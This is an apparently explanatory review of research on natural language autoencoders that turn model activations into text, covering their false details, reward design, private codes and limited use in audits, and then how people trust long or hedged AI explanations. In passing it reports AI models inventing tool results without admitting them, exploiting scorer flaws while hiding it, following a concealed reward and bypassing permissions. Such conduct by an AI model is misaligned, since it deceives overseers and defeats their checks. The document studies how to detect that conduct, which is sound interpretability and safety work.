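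In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether explanations show that a model is inventing a result, using cases where they knew it had. They gave the small open model Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Explanations of activations from the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records". False alarms were rare, with a judge seeing signs of invention in about 1% of explanations from transcripts that had none. But the detection rate varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing don't use this test to compare natural language autoencoders. The verbalizer could also have inferred "mock" from an activation that encodes a failed search and a confident answer.

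### Rabbits, mice and Russian

An experiment on the couplet provides more direct evidence that explanations can capture what drives a model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrot" became "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference, Δ, to the model's activation at the line break:

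$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{mouse}}) - R(z_{\text{rabbit}})$$

The constant α sets the strength of the change. Once α reached about 0.5, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when applied at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

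The experiment supports the explanation's theme, that the model was preparing a line about a rabbit. The edit replaced every mention of the animal at once, including those inside invented quotations, so the result doesn't support any single sentence. Testing the white jacket detail would require a separate edit.

Another worry is that adding a vector made from a text that repeatedly mentions mice might only make the model more likely to write "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address this with a second case. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewards even ones. The model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the vectors made from the two versions. It then gave odd numbers more often than it did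 with a random vector. Neither of the swapped words is a number, so the edit seems to have changed how the model interpreted its situation. But the original behaviour is fragile and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

Explanations have also led researchers to a real fault in training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian before the user wrote "vodka", the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations consistently mentioned that language well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

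This suggested that the model was trying to work out each user's native language, perhaps because of faulty training examples. The researchers searched for such examples and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. The useful claim was a single broad one, "Russian", which recurred at many tokens, and the researchers confirmed it without relying on any of the details.

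Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the claim is better evidence because it was unprompted. If they had asked a model whether an activation represented a Russian speaker, the model could have given a plausible answer from the question alone. An NLA receives no question, so it can't infer an answer this way.

But the explanations may not have been necessary to find the causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, leaving out the causes, and asked for five hypotheses per attempt. One model had the cause of the language switching among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did in six of ten. For each of the other three behaviours, including the planned rhyme, both models did so in at least eight of ten. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes,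 which may have made the causes easier to guess. Even so, these cases are weak evidence that NLAs produce ideas a capable model wouldn't have had without them.

### When the explanation beats the text

If explanations add anything, a reader should sometimes do better with them than with the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations contain facts that the activations should encode, and scores on all five tasks rose during training. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. The researchers note that a language model with the full input would probably do well on every task.

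Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that a model can't easily report from the text. They chose a blogger's age, the period a piece of prose dates from, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B then guessed each attribute using 32 wordings of the question, once from the document and once from explanations of its own activations at four to eight random points in that document.

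For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the explanations. Its activations apparently contain information about authors that the model doesn't use when asked. This is the best evidence that an NLA can give a reader useful information, although the warm start may explain part of the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, wrote the warm-start texts, and the verbalizer may have learned from them to mention things that Qwen3-8B normally leaves out.

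The result can hold even if many details in the explanations are false. An invented quotation in eighteenth-century English doesn't appear in the text, but it still indicates the right century. Explanations can therefore help answer a broad question even if most of their sentences are false.

A stronger reader doesn't seem to need help from the explanations. With only the documents, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that this leaves less for explanations to add, and that a test of hidden knowledge for a more capable model would need harder attributes.

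### Predicting behaviour with the transcript in hand

Auditors usually want to know why a model did something. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether explanations help with this, using behaviours whose causes they could check by experiment.

In one example, Gemma 3 27B explains a short piece of code with a function, randomNum, whose parameters are named max and min. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gives the range as 2 to 9. An investigating agent suspected that the parameter names were misleading Gemma and renamed them "a" and "b". The number of responses with the error fell from 26 of 30 to one.

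Karvonen and colleagues ran over a thousand such investigations on Gemma, mostly on real user conversations, and turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour substantially. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The final test had 1,294 claims.

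Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always had the transcript, and in one condition it could also request NLA explanations up to five times, for up to 32 tokens each time. The score is the chance that it rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With NLA explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 |
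| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 |

None of the three predictors did better with explanations, and Gemini did much worse. Changing the number of requests or tokens didn't change the result for Opus, and neither did a night of automated prompt search. Labeled sparse-autoencoder features didn't help any of the predictors either.

The main reason seems to be that explanations seldom connect causes with effects. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 true claims and found that the explanations explicitly stated the causal link for only three of them (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but most of this information was already in the transcript. Adding the clues to the transcript-based predictions raised the score by only 0.001.

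Explanations changed the predictor's answers, usually to say that an edit would have no effect. This reduced its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. One possible reason is that Opus treated a cause's absence from the explanations as evidence against that cause, even though the explanations rarely mention causes.

In one case, explanations with a reasonable theme misled the predictor, Opus. A user asked about the goals that video streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't named. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for another tool, and changing that setting removed the behaviour. The explanations described Gemma as listing famous streamers, which was plausible because a real streamer uses that name. After reading them, Opus lowered its estimated probability that the change would matter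 from 0.56 to 0.32, although it had traced the name to the default setting without them.

The test is a limited guide to audits. Karvonen and colleagues could include only behaviours that a simple edit can change, and anyone who can make that edit doesn't need an explanation. They also point out that auditors study more sophisticated behaviour, which may have clearer representations, and often want to know what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour. They still conclude that causal claims from such tools are only suggestive evidence. Even a claim about belief, such as that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", is reassuring mainly because it suggests that the model wouldn't have bypassed permissions if it hadn't seen this as legitimate.

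Explanations have been more useful when researchers gave a model a secret. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that an auditing agent without access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret stands out in an explanation because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. Ordinary behaviour usually has its cause in the prompt, where a reader can already find it.

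### Reading for themes

Anthropic advises readers to look for themes in explanations instead of relying on single claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens, compare factual claims with the original text, and confirm their findings with other methods. Anthropic concedes that explanations can contain invented details, and that claims about the model's reasoning could also be invented, which is harder to detect.

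The accuracy figures support this advice, with two reservations. First, more than a third of thematic claims were also unsupported, so a theme is a reasonable starting point for an investigation but not a finding. Second, themes are what a reader of the transcript is most likely to know already. Details could tell that reader more, but about three-quarters of them are wrong. The most valuable themes are those the transcript doesn't suggest, such as "Russian" before any mention of vodka, and they most need checking with an experiment or a search of the training data.

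Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training, but their result doesn't show whether an accurate claim adds information that isn't already in the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, don't include a comparison with someone who read only the transcript. Without one, we generally can't tell how much of a conclusion came from the explanations.

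## Why does training for reconstruction leave false details in place?

Training rewards an explanation for helping the reconstructor recover an activation, and a false explanation can do that well. Suppose a text is about the records of a Korean king. If the reconstructor produces nearly the same vector from the name Jungjong as from Sejong, the verbalizer gets nearly the same reward for either name, whichever one is in the text.

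Training didn't lower the rate of false claims, and researchers who repeated it on smaller models found that the rate rose. There were good reasons to expect training to remove these claims. Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. A claim that reflects nothing in the activation shouldn't help with that, and it uses tokens that could have gone to a true claim. In the deletion test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, true claims mattered more to the reconstruction on average.

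### More information and more errors

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and trained three more with the same recipe. They graded the explanations with three judges, all the same model (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with different inputs. The first judge answered questions about the source text using only the explanation, which measured how useful the explanation was. The second received the explanation and the source text, split the explanation into claims, and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The third received only the explanation and counted unclear wording, self-contradiction and repetition.

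In the released NLAs, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, and these claims took up more than half of an explanation on average. The explanations were still informative enough for the first judge, using nothing else, to pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

In one example, the source text explains that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly describes a clause that gives a man's actual full name, but it supplies the wrong names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. "Gellell" and "Ellzell" look rather like "Grizzell", so the wrong names may still carry some information about the right one. The reconstructor could learn to use that resemblance, but a reader who doesn't know the real name can't.

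Lek and colleagues also tested whether explanations capture more than a text's topic. They paired similar texts that give different answers to the same question, as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" do for "Who lent the book?". The judge answered once from the right explanation and once from the other text's explanation, and they compared the probabilities it gave to the correct answer, y:

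$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{other}})}$$

This measure roughly doubled during training, from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, but most of it came from the other text's explanation misleading the judge. The right explanation raised the probability of the correct answer from 50% with no explanation to roughly 70–80%, which is a real but fairly modest gain for a choice between two answers.

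Errors increased over the same period. Lek and colleagues combined the share of bad claims, R, and the number of writing defects per explanation, D, into an index relative to the start of reinforcement learning:

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

The correlation between this index and FVE was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.90 for Apertus 8B. These figures are weak evidence of a causal link, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. Most of the rise in the index also seems to come from writing defects, whose number roughly doubled or more, while the share of bad claims rose by at most 11 percentage points from an already high level.

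Most of the false claims came from the warm start, before reinforcement learning began. Reconstruction training then did not remove them and added some more.

### What a single guess can't reward

Lek and colleagues argue that the reward also overlooks some true information. The reconstructor makes one guess, u, for each explanation, although many activations may be compatible with it. Both the guess and the activation, h, have length 1, so the squared error is

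$$\lVert h - u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,h\cdot u$$

If μ(z) is the mean of all the activations compatible with explanation z, the average error is 2 − 2μ(z)·u. The best guess points in the same direction as μ(z), which gives

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

So even with a perfect reconstructor, the average reward depends only on the mean of the compatible activations.

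In the paper's illustration, four equally likely activations point up, down, left and right. Their mean is zero, so every guess has an average error of 2. The explanation "horizontal" halves the number of possibilities by ruling out up and down, but left and right also cancel, so the average error is still 2 and the explanation earns no reward.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a copy of the activation mixed with random noise:

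$$x_t = a_t h + b_t\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

Here ε is the noise, and the constants a and b set its amount. The reconstructor has to separate the activation from the noise, and the verbalizer earns more reward the more its explanation helps, over a wide range of noise levels. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify the activation as "right". In the four-direction example, this explanation earns about log 2 more than an uninformative one, which is one bit, the information gained by narrowing four possibilities to two.

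| Model and training | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy on questions about the text | Score for predicting the model's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% | 72.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% | 84.8 |
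| Apertus 8B, standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% | 73.6 |
| Apertus 8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% | 69.6 |

Flow-NLA lowered the share of bad claims by 9 to 17 points and kept most of the usefulness, although its score for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification fell on two of the three models. So informative explanations don't have to come with the extra false claims. But at least three in five claims were still bad. Flow-NLA mostly prevented the deterioration that reinforcement learning usually causes, but did much less to reduce the false claims that were there at the start.

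It is also unclear how much of the improvement the four-direction argument explains. The argument shows that some true information goes unrewarded, not that false information earns a reward. Its example depends on activations cancelling exactly, but a real explanation that rules out some possibilities will nearly always shift the mean slightly. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between their training runs limit what they can attribute to the new reward. They also point out that Flow-NLA may still reward unsupported wording, because it doesn't compare the explanation with the source text.

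### Starting from false statements

A study that Lek and colleagues cite tested the reward more directly by starting an NLA's training with false descriptions. In place of the usual warm-start descriptions, the researchers had Claude write statements that were related to the passage but false. For an advertisement about arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that they came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. The rest of the training followed the usual procedure, with Qwen2.5-7B as the target model.

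| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs were almost equally good at reconstruction, though one wrote about ten times as many true claims as the other. Comparing only their FVE would not reveal this difference. Reinforcement learning made the false NLA very slightly more truthful and the ordinary one much less truthful, which suggests that the reward depends little on whether the claims are true.

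The same researchers found that training quickly removes some kinds of unwanted text. In one run, they ended every warm-start description with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to every explanation, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, such as by comparing a list of shops to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did.

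The difference is probably that remarks about Carthage carry no information about the activation. Explanations had a limit of 150 tokens, so a sentence that never changes takes up space that could go to words that improve the reconstruction. A false claim about Portuguese fishing villages changes with the text, so it can still help the reconstructor. This training therefore discourages one kind of verbosity but does little to discourage overclaiming. Some verbosity also remains, since Lek and colleagues' count of writing defects includes repetition and filler.

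The researchers offer two hypotheses for how an NLA can reconstruct activations so well from false statements. The first is that reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods, and both NLAs learned to do the same. For a passage that broke off at "exer", both NLAs identified that fragment but invented most of the rest. Earlier work found that deleting an explanation's last paragraph, which describes the final token, ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two together hardly affects it. An NLA trained to write only that last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67.

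The other hypothesis is that the false claims follow a pattern. If explanations often mention fishing villages when the passage is about textiles, the reconstructor can learn the connection, much as it could learn to use a misspelled surname. Both hypotheses may be correct, but the first has stronger evidence. It implies that most of an explanation affects the score too little for training to correct it. The experiments used only one small model and 20,000 documents, so larger NLAs may depend less on the final token.

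### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the reconstruction depends on each specific claim. For every claim, a model wrote a copy of the explanation, z, in which that claim alone was replaced with a false alternative. Dingeto then measured how much the reconstruction score fell:

$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

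A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than a reconstruction of some other activation. The explanations, from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.84 on average. But changing a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

These percentages are lower bounds, because the test is not very sensitive. When Dingeto ran a control with topics that the activations were known to encode, the test detected only 28% of them. If the main test missed specific claims at the same rate, the reconstruction would depend on about 7.5% of those claims. This correction is rough, but it suggests that the great majority of details could be changed with little effect on the reward.

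Dingeto also altered whole explanations to find out what the reconstructor uses:

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide grammatical words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide the words that carry content | 4% |

So the reconstructor depends on the general meaning, and the exact wording matters little. This fits the claim-by-claim results, since changing one name usually leaves the general meaning intact.

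Many of the details may not have been available to the verbalizer. Dingeto trained simple classifiers to read information from single activations. Corrected for chance, their recovery rate was about 6% for specific facts and 18% for the general subject. The classifiers may have missed facts stored in a more complicated form, but if a name is missing from the activation, the verbalizer can only guess it or leave it out. Its warm start trained it to include names, and the reward does little to discourage them.

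Choosing among several explanations doesn't help much either. When Dingeto generated five for each activation and let a judge pick the most truthful, the rate of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%. Two attempts to train the verbalizer to write claims that the reconstruction depends on also failed. Both raised the training score, mainly by merging and restructuring sentences, but neither improved results on the separate claim-by-claim test.

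### When a false word becomes a code

It is hard to know exactly which facts an activation from real text contains, so Dingeto also trained small models on artificial stories. Each story fills five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto reads the activation after the first three slots, so it can't contain the activity or the ending.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation puts her at a market with a mirror, and adds that she later paints and finally finds a shell. Only her name is right, but the reconstruction score is 0.94. The reconstruction depends much more on three of the false words than on her name. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowers the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while changing "Mia" changes it by only 0.01.

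Dingeto calls such words private codes. The reconstructor has learned to decode "mirror" differently from how an English reader would understand it. "Paint" is the clearest case, because it fills a slot whose real content the activation cannot hold. The verbalizer and reconstructor use that slot to pass on other information. Codes appeared in all five runs of ordinary training. They can arise without design or any intention to deceive, because the two models train together and training reinforces any convention that improves the score.

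To check that these were private conventions, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbalizer. The share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained important, which would not have happened if the new reconstructor were simply worse.

There is less evidence of private codes in NLAs for real models. The released Qwen NLA kept most of its score when its explanations were paraphrased, which would break a code that relied on unusual wording. But this test can't rule out a code that relies on consistently false claims. If an NLA regularly wrote "market" for activations about forests, a paraphrase with "bazaar" might preserve the code because it would keep the false meaning.

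Dingeto's remedy is to change the target model instead. During its training, extra components force it to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial stories, new NLAs then described those facts almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared. On a real but very small model, Pythia-160M, 44% of the context words in the explanations were true, compared with 6% without the extra components. An auditor who receives a finished model can't use the method, and it works only for facts chosen in advance. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of ordinary further training.

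### Four truth rates for one model

These studies give very different truth rates for NLAs of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Lek and colleagues' figures imply that 7% of claims were supported in Anthropic's released version and 16% in their own version. The study with false warm starts reports 7.6% for its ordinary NLA, and Dingeto's selection experiment implies about 25% before selection. Ranking the NLAs by these numbers would be a mistake.

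Lek and colleagues took their claims from explanations of texts used in classification tasks, and excluded predictions about what comes next. The study with false warm starts used longer web passages, and its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, could give partial credit. Dingeto focused on specific claims. A reasonable guess can also count as unsupported because a short source text leaves so much out.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 64% of thematic claims true. That figure may differ from the results for small models partly because the NLA was better, but nobody has measured both with the same judge and texts. Comparisons within one study, such as standard training against Flow-NLA, are safer.

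The choice of model used to edit the claims can also change the result. Dingeto found that one model changed only the intended claim in 68% of its edits, compared with 99% for another. The first model's oversized edits made the reconstruction seem to depend on about seven times as many claims as the second model's edits did.

### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction reward doesn't test whether an explanation is right about what an activation does. They give the example of an explanation that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation and may be all that the reconstructor needs. The second part describes what the activation does. If it doesn't change the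 reconstruction, the reward is the same whether it is true, false or missing. If it does, it is rewarded for moving the vector closer to the target, and a false claim could do that just as well.

Reconstruction scores can also miss differences between true descriptions. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas. If a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, only the first phrase shows how the model got to Texas. If a reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from each phrase, both would get the same score.

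Šekrst and Geld argue that the results of Anthropic's deletion experiment fit a test of closeness better than a test of truth. A test of truth would treat all false claims alike, but the reconstructor favoured false claims related to the text over unrelated ones, as a test of closeness would. True claims also tend to be closest, which would explain why they mattered most. All the deleted claims were about the source text, so the experiment provides no evidence about claims like "softening bad news".

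In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) states a similar idea as a conjecture that training for reconstruction rewards an account for distinguishing one activation from another, whether or not the account is true. The intuition is that two accounts that differ in one claim are nearly the same text, so a reconstructor whose output changes smoothly with wording will turn them into nearly the same vector. Denamganaï doesn't prove the conjecture and considers its strongest version probably false, since truth and good reconstruction could coincide for some kinds of data.

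The test used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and scored explanations with the NLA's own reconstructor. An explanation won a comparison if its reconstruction was closer to the real activation. The NLA's explanations won all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. Against copies with one claim changed, they won only 60.2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing (95% interval 47% to 73%, over 35 conversations).

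The reconstructor was more sensitive to harmless rewording than to a small change in the facts. Edits such as changing "trademark" to "copyright" increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Substituting an explanation of another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

The 60.2% is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true. When Lek and colleagues tested a released NLA for this model on different texts, they judged 93% of its claims to be bad. If "trademark" was itself invented, the comparison was between two false claims, and there is no reason to expect one to do better than the other. A better test would use only claims that the conversation confirms. The tiny changes in reconstruction error don't depend on this assumption, so they are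 stronger evidence that single claims have little effect on the reward.

### Replies from experiments

The best reply to this argument is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by steering it with edited explanations, as in the rabbit and reward experiments. The edited words must therefore correspond to something the model uses.

Šekrst and Geld accept these results but think the evidence comes from the steering experiment rather than the reconstruction score. The edited word selects a different region of activation space, and only the model's later behaviour shows what that region does. They also read the reward experiment more cautiously. The edited vector may only carry the message that even numbers bring a penalty, and the model may respond as it would to the same message in a prompt. In that case, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but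 not that it was a belief.

This objection seems right but limited, because explanations can still be a useful source of hypotheses that an experiment can then confirm. In another of Anthropic's cases, researchers rigged a tool to return a wrong result, and the model gave its own earlier answer instead. The explanations described the model's processing as relying on that stored answer, and attribution graphs confirmed this.

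Agreement with sparse-autoencoder features is weaker support because these features are usually broad. They mostly help identify the activation, which reconstruction already tests.

More seriously, independent checks are hardest to find where auditors most need them. Researchers can steer a model to test whether it planned a rhyme, and they can search the training data for faulty examples. But Šekrst and Geld point out that for a model's hidden goal or private suspicion, researchers know the right answer only in models where they planted it.

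### Knowledge from the verbalizer itself

Some false details may come from the verbalizer's world knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied two older methods in which one model describes another's activations. They showed that common tests of these methods are too easy. On questions such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from the text alone, the same share that the better of the two methods answered correctly from activations.

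They then trained target models on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports. When both the people and the answers were made up, neither method recovered any of the facts, even though the target had learned them. When only the verbalizer had learned the facts, it answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and question. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge would have scored zero.

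The verbalizer in an NLA starts as a copy of the target model, so the two contain much the same knowledge. This makes it harder to tell where a correct fact in an explanation came from. For example, when Anthropic audited a model with a hidden motive, the motive didn't appear in the NLA's training data, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the verbalizer's starting weights already held implicit knowledge of it.

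*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides a cleaner test by applying existing verbalizers to twelve fine-tuned models that hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever using it. The verbalizers had trained only with the original models, so they had never learned which word was secret, but their explanations still contained it at 14% to 27% of positions.

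This is good evidence that an NLA can recover a specific detail from an activation. It also partly answers the objection that verbalizers just reconstruct nearby text, since the word never appears there. But a verbalizer could still produce "moon" from an activation that encodes only hints about tides and night skies.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. Subtracting one from the other should cancel much of what both encode about the text. They recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested, and further training on such differences improved the results for held-out models. In both studies, though, fine-tuning had made a single word central to the model's behaviour, so that word was probably much easier to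 recover than a name mentioned once in passing.

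## Do readers and model judges trust longer, more confident explanations too much?

People probably trust longer, more confident explanations too much. In the most direct experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them notice which answers were wrong. Older model judges favoured long answers, but those released in 2026 tend to give padded answers lower scores. None of this work used interpretability labels, so it bears on them only indirectly.

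### More words, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and most participants knew too little to check the answers themselves, so they had to go by the model's explanation.

The researchers measured how often people rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the possible answers, scored 0.75 to 0.78. So the models had information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations.

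In a second experiment, 179 of the participants read explanations in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones, depending on the model. The third length was a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [B]".

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it didn't (a Bayes factor of 25), which is strong evidence that the effect exists but doesn't measure its size. People scored 0.54 at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, so the extra words didn't help.

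The length of an explanation was no guide to whether the answer was right, because the researchers set it through the prompt for correct and incorrect answers alike. In other settings, it can be reasonable to trust an answer more when it comes with reasons.

Longer answers don't always persuade people more. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) studied how chatbots change people's minds and found that neither the length nor the readability of the answers predicted how far participants were persuaded. The evidence is weak, because tailoring the answers to the user also made them 21 words longer, and the analysis can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of length.

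Longer explanations also aren't always more detailed, and length and detail can be linked to opposite outcomes. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined what students wrote after an AI tutor replied to them. Each additional 100 words in the reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding, while concrete elaboration was associated with higher odds at any given length. The study didn't assign lengths at random, and tutors may write more to students who are badly confused.

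### What happens when a model admits doubt

In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident with "somewhat sure", and most confident with "sure". In the subset of responses whose wording happened to match the model's real confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

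Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested the effect of expressed doubt on 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had access to a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the doubt was impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

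| Group | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI (out of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |

First-person doubt raised accuracy by nine points. The differences for impersonal doubt went the same way but weren't statistically significant.

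The hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was correct, so people couldn't use them to decide which answers to reject. They seem to have worked by making people warier in general, since the first-person group did about as well on answers without a hedge (74%) as on those with one (76%). That group was also less willing to use the system again. Because the AI was wrong half the time, almost anything that reduced reliance on it would have helped. With a more reliable system, hedges placed at random could do harm.

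This result is encouraging when applied to the details in activation explanations. Source texts supported only about a quarter of the details in explanations of Claude Opus 4.6, so a reader who became warier of all of them would usually be right to doubt a given detail.

The last row of the table may matter more for labels. People without the AI did best, and 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those whose AI expressed no doubt. If labels affect readers as the AI did, a confident label will discourage them from checking the activating texts, where they could find its errors.

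More precise warnings can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more, apparently without making them better at finding errors. Marking uncertainty about relations within an answer led people to follow fewer links and run fewer searches. Highlighting the doubtful words in a label might therefore lead readers to assume somebody has checked the rest.

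### Persuasive, but also a little informative

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, varied the kind of explanation instead of its length. They recruited people with a school-level background in science and gave each of them eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI's answers. Half the answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups, and their acceptance rates can be worked out from the published precision and recall:

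| What people read with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
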